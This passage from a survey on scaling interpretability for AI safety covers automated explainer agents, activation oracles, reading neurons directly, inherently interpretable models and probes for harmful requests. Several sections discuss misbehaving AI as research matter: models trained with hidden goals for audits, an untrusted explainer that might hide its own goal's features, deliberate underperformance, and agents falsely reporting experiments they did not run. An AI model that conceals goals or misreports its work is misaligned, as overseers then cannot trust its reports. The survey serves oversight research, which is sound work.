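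Other agents can search the target model's training data, or steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its residual stream. *Mechanist* (2026) divides the work among four agents, which propose hypotheses, run experiments from a library of 32 methods, verify the results and revise whatever failed. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes an agent that would also repair the target model. It would turn a user's correction into a hypothesis about the faulty component, locate that component and choose how to change it.

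### Finding the cat feature

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes agents searching for single features in a dictionary of 131,072 features for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. An agent receives a concept, such as "cat", and writes short test texts. For each batch of texts, it can see either the most active features or the activations of features it names. It then submits the one feature it thinks best represents the concept.

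In the cat search, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature that fired at a strength of 32.9 on sentences about cats. Claude then wrote texts that contained the letters "cat" but had nothing to do with the animal. The candidate fired at 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters. Claude rejected it and submitted the feature that human experts had chosen.

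An explainer that is given only texts on which a feature fires can't run this test. It could easily have labelled the candidate "cats", which would have been too broad, like GPT-4's label for the "stop" neuron.

The same model failed when it looked for a feature for Portuguese text. As a sensible test, it wrote a sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English about going to the bakery. But the feature it submitted fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8), and steering with it never made Gemma write Portuguese.

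### From single neurons to hidden goals

An early system of this kind was MAIA, which a team at MIT built in 2024 to explain neurons in vision models. It could find images that activated a neuron, generate or edit images to test a guess, and revise the guess. Its descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour about as well as human experts' descriptions did, but it sometimes settled on its first guess too readily.

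In July 2025 Anthropic reported on agents that audit whole models. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and an agent had to find the goal by talking to the model, searching its training data and inspecting its SAE features. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. A second agent that combined the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. In an earlier exercise with the same kind of model, three of four human teams found the goal.

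Running more investigations makes it likely that at least one will succeed. If each had an independent 13% chance, ten would include a success with probability

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

But somebody then has to pick out the right report from the wrong ones. Anthropic could count successes because it had planted the goal. With an ordinary model, nobody would already know the answer to check the reports against.

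### How good are the 2026 agents?

Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on 20 concepts, with three runs each. These are some of the scores:

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

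Rank measures how strongly the feature activates on relevant text compared with the rest of the dictionary, relative to the experts' choice. Selectivity measures how well it separates relevant text from other text, including near misses. A score of 92.9 means that a relevant text activates the feature more than a control text does about 96% of the time. Steering measures how much the feature pushes Gemma's output towards the concept. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, the best agent's features added about 1.3 points and the experts' about 2.3.

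The steering gap probably exaggerates the agents' weakness. The agents could measure activations during the search but could not try steering before submitting a feature. Some of the experts' features came from public steering presets, so people had already chosen them for how well they steer.

Misread results are a more serious problem, because a better tool would not have prevented them. When GLM-5.2 looked for a feature for clinical symptoms, its candidate fired at 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. Testing more candidates did not guarantee better results. Claude Opus 5 tested an average of 80 features per search and Kimi K3 tested 32, but their overall scores were almost equal.

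These searches use little compute on the target model, since they run Gemma on only a few dozen short texts. The agent's own reasoning presumably uses most of the compute. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 14 tool calls per feature. At that rate, investigating the 55 features on a typical pruned attribution graph would take about 800 calls, and investigating all 12 million alive features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 170 million. Agents are therefore better suited to investigating features that matter to a particular question than to covering whole dictionaries.

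An agent's extra experiments are useful only if they improve the explanation. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with Claude prompted once to explain a fixed set of experimental results. On six circuits from published research, with 8 to 64 components each, both methods produced explanations fairly close to the human ones, and the agent had no consistent advantage.

The comparison may be unfair to the agent because the human explanations are not always right, and an agent can lose marks for noticing a mistake. For example, earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

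Later work suggests that agents have more trouble testing hypotheses than thinking of them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents could write useful explanations of circuits, but no model was consistently the best. The agents' reliability depended on how well they designed validation tests and ran code.

### Answering questions from activations

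Another approach is to train a language model to answer plain-language questions about the target model's activations. LatentQA, which researchers at Berkeley introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a copy of the target to do this. For example, if the target is prompted to talk like a pirate, the copy receives the resulting activations but not the prompt, and is trained to answer questions such as how the assistant will speak.

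Activation oracles, from late 2025, extend the method to a wider range of training tasks. Researchers tested them on models trained to keep secrets, such as a word they hint at but refuse to say. Predictive concept decoders, which the research organisation Transluce introduced at about the same time, first reduce the activations to a short list of active concepts. They then answer using only that list, so a person can see what the answer was based on.

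Once trained, these explainers are cheap to use. Take a target and an explainer with 8 billion parameters each, a 1,000-token prompt, and 200 tokens for the question and answer. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, the total is

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}200 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOPs}$$

That is about 0.04 seconds of H100 time at 50% efficiency. Generating text uses GPUs less efficiently, so a real answer might take a second or more. A full attribution graph for a prompt of the same length on a model of similar size would take about an hour, and a person would still have to read it.

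The explainer's answers are harder to trust than a graph, because they give a conclusion without showing how the target reached its output. Researchers check accuracy by planting secrets and instructions, so that they know the right answer. They also need to rule out guessing. Activations contain much of the prompt's content, so the explainer could infer from it what a typical model would do. If it does, a language model given only the text would do just as well.

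Good answers on these tests also don't necessarily help an agent with a larger investigation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports no clear gain from giving interpretability agents activation oracles.

Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sets out Transluce's plan for a more ambitious successor. Developers would train a model on a large collection of experiments on one target, then on oversight tasks with verified answers, and finally on questions in ordinary language. The model would have to turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it. For example, if asked when the target deliberately underperforms, it might supply prompts that people could use to confirm the behaviour. Such evidence is much easier to check than a bare answer. But the training experiments concern only one target,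 so developers would presumably have to repeat that part of the work for each new generation of target models.

### Do explainers improve as fast as their targets?

The main reason for optimism about cost is that better AI models are also better researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each run could use up to 40 H100 hours. The baseline was the best human attempt on each task, drawn from 24 experts, with at least two attempting each task.

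The experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, and a lab could run many at once. The compute efficiency of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Progress in the final score has not sped up.

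These gains may only partly carry over to interpretability. TasteVal's tasks give the researcher a score to improve, whereas an analyst explaining a circuit has no score for whether the explanation is true. Models also seem worse at judging which research is worth doing. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had marked the better proposal in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

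On SAEScientist-Bench, agents with higher general ability tended to do better (rank correlation 0.80). But they all studied the same model, Gemma 2 9B, which is far weaker than any of the leading agents. The benchmark can therefore show that agents are getting better at interpreting an old model, but not that they are improving fast enough to interpret new ones.

A striking recent result has an even larger gap between explainer and target. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools. Astra identified the game the network had learned to play, Breakout, with 99% confidence. Astra also found a fault in the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B that caused loops in the model's reasoning. By editing 0.016% of the weights, Astra raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

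Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replies that a good human researcher could do the same. The game network's inputs correspond to labelled squares on a grid, so three lines of code can show which squares matter, and the picture often reveals the answer. Whether or not a human could do it, the result is little evidence of how well an LLM could read a model as capable as itself. A model with 9 billion parameters has about 500,000 times as many weights as the game network.

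### Who checks the agents?

Agents save human time only on the work that they take over. If checking makes up a share $c$ of the human work and still needs people, agents can reduce human time by at most a factor of $1/c$. Suppose an analyst spends three hours interpreting an attribution graph and one hour checking the conclusion. An agent that does all the interpretation reduces the analyst's time from four hours to one, and a faster agent would not reduce it further.

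In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes such a division of labour. He gave an Anthropic model called Fable some ideas about a recent interpretability paper and let it run six sets of experiments on open models almost autonomously. He discussed the design with it and spent time understanding the results. He says he would never have had time to run the experiments himself. He also says that he isn't an expert and that the design may not make sense to one, so the conclusions aren't ready to use.

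Agents can do some of the checking. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a system that checks whether research agents followed their plans, whether their experiments can be rerun and whether the findings extend to new cases. This helps because agents sometimes claim to have removed a component and measured the effect when their code shows they didn't. But the checking agents also make mistakes, and the speaker says the field doesn't yet have the tools to evaluate them. Cammarata hopes to test explanations of neurons with experiments "at agentic scale", which would produce many more claims to check.

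Haklay and colleagues developed a test that relies on the target model instead of a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test scores an agent's grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Across five circuits, human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The test can compare thousands of groupings without human labour, but it doesn't check whether the description of a group is right.

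### When the explainer and the judge make the same mistake

Using a second model as a judge works best when the two models make different mistakes. For example, if an explainer gets 20% of its explanations wrong and the judge misses a fifth of those errors, 4% of all explanations are wrong but pass the check. If the judge makes similar mistakes to the explainer and misses nine tenths of the errors, the figure rises to 18%.

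Haklay and colleagues found that memorisation was a likely source of such overlap. When asked directly, Claude could reproduce the published circuit for the Mary and John task, including the numbers of individual attention heads, but it had not mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, had also memorised the circuit. An explanation could therefore agree with the published one because both models had been trained on the paper.

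To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed Claude's experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the random share rose above 70%, then dropped sharply, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below 70%, either Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise, or it filled the gaps from memory.

The explainer may also share the target's mistakes, especially if it started as a copy of it, as in LatentQA. If the target confuses two concepts, the copy may also confuse them when it describes the activations.

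Deliberate deception would be worse than shared confusion. The best available explainer for a lab's most capable model may be that same model or a closely related one. If the explainer has a hidden goal, it might describe the features behind that goal as harmless. People can still test a mechanism it reports by changing the features involved, as in the Dallas example, but this doesn't work for a report that the model has no hidden goal. An untrusted explainer can therefore help people find problems, but they can't rely on it to rule problems out.

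### Can a weaker model interpret a stronger one?

Instead of relying on an untrusted explainer, a lab could use an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust. In the November 2026 post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The argument is based on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they learn from large and varied data. If two models represent "France" in much the same way, the weaker one should be able to interpret the stronger one's activations.

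Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They took one model's activation at the word "France" and inserted it into another model at "Germany", in the sentence "The capital of Germany is". Before inserting it, they centred the activation, rotated it and multiplied it by a single scale factor:

$$\hat{z}_B = \mu_B + sR(z_A - \mu_A)$$

Here $z_A$ is the donor's activation, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average activations, $R$ is the rotation and $s$ is the scale. They calculated $R$ and $s$ from fewer than 5,000 facts, without training either model. If the transfer works, the second model outputs "Paris".

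Across 20 pairs of models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the method worked a median of 41% of the time. Inserting the second model's own activation for "France" worked 55% of the time, while random rotations and other controls worked at most 2.2% of the time. The method also worked from larger models to smaller ones. It succeeded 38% of the time from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 63% for the smaller model's own activations. It succeeded 39% of the time from Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 2 9B, compared with 53% for the smaller model's own activations.

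So a model with about a tenth of the parameters can often use a larger model's representation of a fact. Explaining a representation is a different task from using it, but labelling neurons also didn't require an explainer larger than the target. Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that many later papers argue the hypothesis doesn't always hold.

The larger limitation is that Cheng and colleagues calculated the rotation and measured transfer on facts that both models already knew. In a separate test, they used donor activations to help models recall facts they had failed to retrieve. This worked 18% of the time, but those facts were also already stored in the receiving model's weights. A weaker explainer may therefore be able to interpret a stronger model's representations of capital cities but not describe a strategy or concept that the explainer never learned.

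## Can the cost be avoided by reading neurons directly or by building readable models?

Training dictionaries takes most of the compute in the estimates so far, and two companies argue that researchers can skip this step. Researchers at Goodfire say that a language model's own neurons are readable enough to study directly. Guide Labs trains new models with labelled concepts built in. Both companies sell interpretability products, so they gain if people accept these claims.

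### Was the early evidence misread?

The belief that neurons are too mixed to interpret comes partly from work around 2019 on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had apparently stored "car" as a combination of neurons from which later layers could recover it.

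In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata says that researchers misread both examples. He now thinks the first neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In the second example, no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons, so the network can't have stored the car there. He knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

Cammarata's main evidence is the network's last layer, where researchers originally found almost no easily interpreted neurons. He blames weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

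He also trained versions across a 300-fold range in size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks should instead have mixed more unrelated things in each neuron, because they have less room.

This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, so it may never need many more concepts than it has neurons. A language model must handle many more rare concepts, and rare features are the ones the toy network in the first section stored in superposition.

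### Neurons in language models

The early results for language models were also poor. When Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata thinks better tools and newer models improve the results.

In most current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers. If $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, neuron $i$ has the activation

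$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

and the output of the MLP is the sum

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the two directions the neuron reads, and $w_i$ is the direction it writes. The activation can be positive or negative, and these two poles can have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

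These percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also fires weakly on people related to him. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends what it detects step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An analyst who saw only the finished neuron might well think its jobs were unrelated.

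Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. But the detailed measurements Goodfire published in November come from a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, a common estimate for language models, this is equivalent to losing a little under half of the training compute. By this rough comparison, OpenAI's largest GPT-4 dictionary did more damage. It replaced activations at only one layer, but raised the loss by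 as much as losing 90% of the training compute would.

Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron's main role involves Colorado, but it has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Some neurons did have several roles.

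AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which another model had to use in three ways:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of a deleted neuron undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have undone.
- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

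The first result is the weakest because, as noted earlier, random passages are easy to rule out. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 100, and the 5% error rate applies equally to active and silent passages, about five out of six passages that match the description would be false alarms. The third result is more convincing because a vague or mistaken description would rarely help anyone write such text.

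Researchers outside Goodfire also found some support for this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing at most layers.

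One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the output matters. It fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the token "John". The automated description from Choi and colleagues' project, which relies on the text that activates the neuron, does not mention the name.

### What the critics say

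Cammarata's essay drew a great deal of praise. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had its own interest in Goodfire, however, having held talks with the company about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

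Other researchers were much less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and thinks the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much.

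Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the essay does not offer a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. An analyst may know that one neuron responds to Texas and another to capitals without knowing how the model combines thousands of such neurons to answer a question. Potts's objection is somewhat weaker since Goodfire published its measurements in November, but most of the work of connecting neurons remains to be done.

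The most useful criticism for estimating costs comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models (models without separate experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

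| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

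Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. If we include it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. In dense Gemma 3 models the share is 21.5% at best.

Expert neurons may look clean partly because of the router. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will look specialised whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet repeated this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

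None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the answer may also depend on the text.

### The price of reading neurons

If Goodfire is right, several of the costs described earlier disappear. Nobody has to train a dictionary or store activations for it. The MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so there is no reconstruction error, although an analyst who ignores weak activations still omits part of that output. The number of neurons is also known in advance.

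That number grows more slowly than the model. Each neuron has three vectors, $g_i$, $u_i$ and $w_i$, with one entry for each dimension of the residual stream. A model with $P$ parameters in its MLPs and a residual stream of width $d$ therefore has

$$\frac{P}{3d}$$

neurons. Gemma 3's largest model has 100 times as many parameters as its smallest but only 36 times as many neurons, about 1.3 million. At the 4.6 cents per neuron that Choi and colleagues paid, labelling them all would cost about $61,000. Describing and testing the 12 million features in Anthropic's dictionary for a single layer would cost more than twice as much.

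By the formula, a model with a trillion parameters, nearly all of them in MLPs, and Kimi K2's width of 7,168 would have about 47 million neurons, and labelling them would cost around $2.1 million. Better labels would cost more, because the text that activates a neuron can be a poor guide to what it does, as with the "John" neuron. Haklay and colleagues' agent needed 14 tool calls per component. At the same rate per neuron, Gemma 3 27B would take about 19 million calls.

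Tracing the connections between neurons looks harder. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 20-token prompt involves 5.7 million active neurons, compared with about 4,700 active features in the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A complete graph would have up to 16 trillion edges and take up about 65 terabytes. These figures overstate the problem, because no CLT comes close to meeting the 2.9% limit, and explaining one output token takes far fewer neurons than preserving all of the model's abilities. Arora and colleagues needed only nine GPU-seconds per prompt to trace arithmetic through neurons, though a person or an agent still has to read the resulting graph.

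Rare knowledge is another difficulty. Llama-3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and surely knows more facts than that, so many facts can't have a neuron of their own. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until they change many of its neurons. Most of those neurons stand for related concepts, so an analyst can read them, but must first find the right combination, and there are vastly more combinations than neurons. Cammarata leaves this problem open, and it determines whether a complete list of neuron labels would be most of an explanation or only the start of one.

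Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but doubts that it also occurs in the neurons. She argues that interference from both together would produce too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth the effort. She adds that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's parameters into components finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. If she is right, reading neurons could replace dictionaries for MLPs, but anyone who wants to read the residual stream itself would still need a dictionary.

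Neurons are already useful for some practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches by keyword or similarity, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. For an analyst without the resources for a dictionary, these are good results from very little compute.

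### Building the concepts in

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes a way to train a model so that its concepts have human-readable names from the start.

They first needed a list of concepts. Their annotation system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label passages with these concepts and ran it on more than a trillion tokens of training text.

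The model itself is an ordinary transformer with a concept module between its last layer and the output head, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible token. The module splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = h_{\text{known}} + h_{\text{discovered}} + h_{\text{residual}}$$

The first part contains concepts from the list. The second contains further concepts that the model finds for itself during training, and the third is whatever remains. Because the output head is linear, the score of any token $y$ is an exact sum of three contributions:

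$$\ell_y = w_y \cdot h_{\text{known}} + w_y \cdot h_{\text{discovered}} + w_y \cdot h_{\text{residual}}$$

Suppose the token "Austin" has a score of 5, with 3 points from known concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the residual (made-up numbers). Concepts then account for 90% of the score, but only 60% comes from concepts that people named in advance, so somebody still has to label the discovered ones.

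During training, the model learns to predict text, detect the known concepts and rebuild the final vector at the same time. Another loss term penalises overlap between the information in the known and discovered parts. A developer can later strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its contribution, without retraining the model.

Guide Labs' main model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. This helps researchers explain its outputs, because they can hide a word to measure its influence without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

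### Does a readable model stay readable as it grows?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports four measurements on models trained across three orders of magnitude of compute:

- how accurately the module detects the known concepts
- how well it keeps known and discovered concepts separate
- how much of each prediction passes through concepts instead of the residual
- how closely the tokens that a concept promotes match its human label.

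All four improved with compute, both in diffusion models and in ordinary models that predict one token at a time. The researchers first fitted each measurement $m$ to compute $C$ alone:

$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

Here $e$ is the value that the measurement approaches in very large models. The fits explained between 49% and 75% of the variation. Treating the number of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$ separately raised this to between 62% and 94%:

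$$m = e \pm \left(\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)$$

Detection and separation improved mainly with more parameters, while the match with human labels improved mainly with more text. A developer could use this to decide how to spend a training budget. The laws also closely predicted three of the four measurements for Steerling-8B from much smaller models. The fourth, separation, was better than predicted.

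That is the opposite of the trend for dictionaries, where larger models needed more features to reach the same error. But Guide Labs kept the list of concepts fixed. A larger model presumably knows more rare things, so the list can cover a shrinking share of what the model knows even while all the measurements improve. The list has 33,000 entries, while Anthropic's largest dictionary had 12 million alive features and still lacked one for many London boroughs.

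Much of the low overhead also comes from the fixed list. The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to make up less than 1% in the largest models. If the module instead stored a 4,096-dimensional vector for each of 12 million concepts, it would need about 49 billion parameters, six times as many as the whole model.

The module's position also means that it shows which concepts the final vector contains, but not how the layers below produced them. For the Dallas question, it might show that the model ended up with concepts for Texas and capital cities, but not the two routes to "Austin" that the attribution graph revealed. Guide Labs describes its four measurements as necessary properties, and a model could have all of them while most of its computation remained unexplained.

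### What capability does it cost?

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the models also differ in their data and training.

The comparison between small models with and without the concept module is more informative. Madsen and colleagues found that the module shifts the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, and conclude that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. But a fixed change in an exponent can still produce a growing penalty. If the loss fell as $C^{-0.049}$ instead of $C^{-0.050}$, each thousandfold increase in compute would add 15% to the compute needed to match an ordinary model. Such a difference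 would be hard to detect over three orders of magnitude of compute. Their law for Steerling-8B's own loss was off by up to 0.11 nats (the usual unit of loss), or about 12% in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token.

A developer competing at the frontier might not accept even a small penalty, though it could cost less than training dictionaries for every layer afterwards. The results also apply only to models trained this way. A lab that wanted the same explanations for an existing model would need to annotate its training text and pretrain a replacement, which might not behave like the original.

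## How much of a model has to be interpreted for a safety purpose?

Many safety questions can be answered by interpreting only a small part of a model, whereas the cost estimates so far are mostly for a whole model, or at least a whole layer. Researchers at Google DeepMind needed only one direction in the activations of one layer to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, and a single GPU could find that direction in about a minute.

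### What a missed feature costs

The most demanding aim is to list everything a model represents and conclude from the list that the model contains no dangerous mechanism. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this plan "enumerative safety" and thinks many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped SAEs would lead to it. Other aims require interpreting far less of the model.

| Aim | Example | Coverage needed | Effect of a missed feature |
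|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out dangerous mechanisms | Does the model have any hidden goal? | Nearly everything, on every kind of input | The conclusion may be wrong |
| Answering a specific question | Is the model lying in this answer? | One concept, wherever the question comes up | None, unless the question depends on it |
| Finding leads for other tests | What should an auditor look at next? | Anything that turns out to be useful | One lead fewer |

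Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for about 60% of London boroughs. Suppose a dictionary has the same chance of covering each of five concepts linked to a hidden goal, independently of the others. An auditor who needs only one of them as a lead will probably succeed, because the dictionary covers at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$$

If the five concepts belong to five separate dangers, ruling them all out requires a feature for each, and the probability of having all five is $0.6^5$, or about 0.08. This assumes that gaps are independent, but real gaps are not, because dictionaries mostly lack rare concepts, and a dangerous concept may well be rare.

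Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in a July 2025 interview that he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarises his more modest hope as catching 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. If the misses on a covered concept were random, an analyst would almost certainly catch it at least once in ten uses, but would never catch the 10% of concepts that aren't covered.

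A good reconstruction score does not show that a list of features is nearly complete. Korznikov and colleagues tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Dictionaries trained on real models often explain a similar share of the variance.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to know whether SAEs could help with a task that matters outside interpretability, and chose the detection of harmful intent in users' requests. The simple alternative was a linear probe, a classifier that gives an activation $x$ the score

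$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples. In Gemma 2 9B, this means fitting 3,585 numbers.

The researchers expected probes built from a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few readable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They took harmful and harmless requests from public collections and added jailbreaks (text meant to trick the model into complying) to some of the harmful ones. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking how many words a harmful request contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

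The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 features could, and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

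The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the real activations performed only 0.0018 worse on familiar prompts, but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones.

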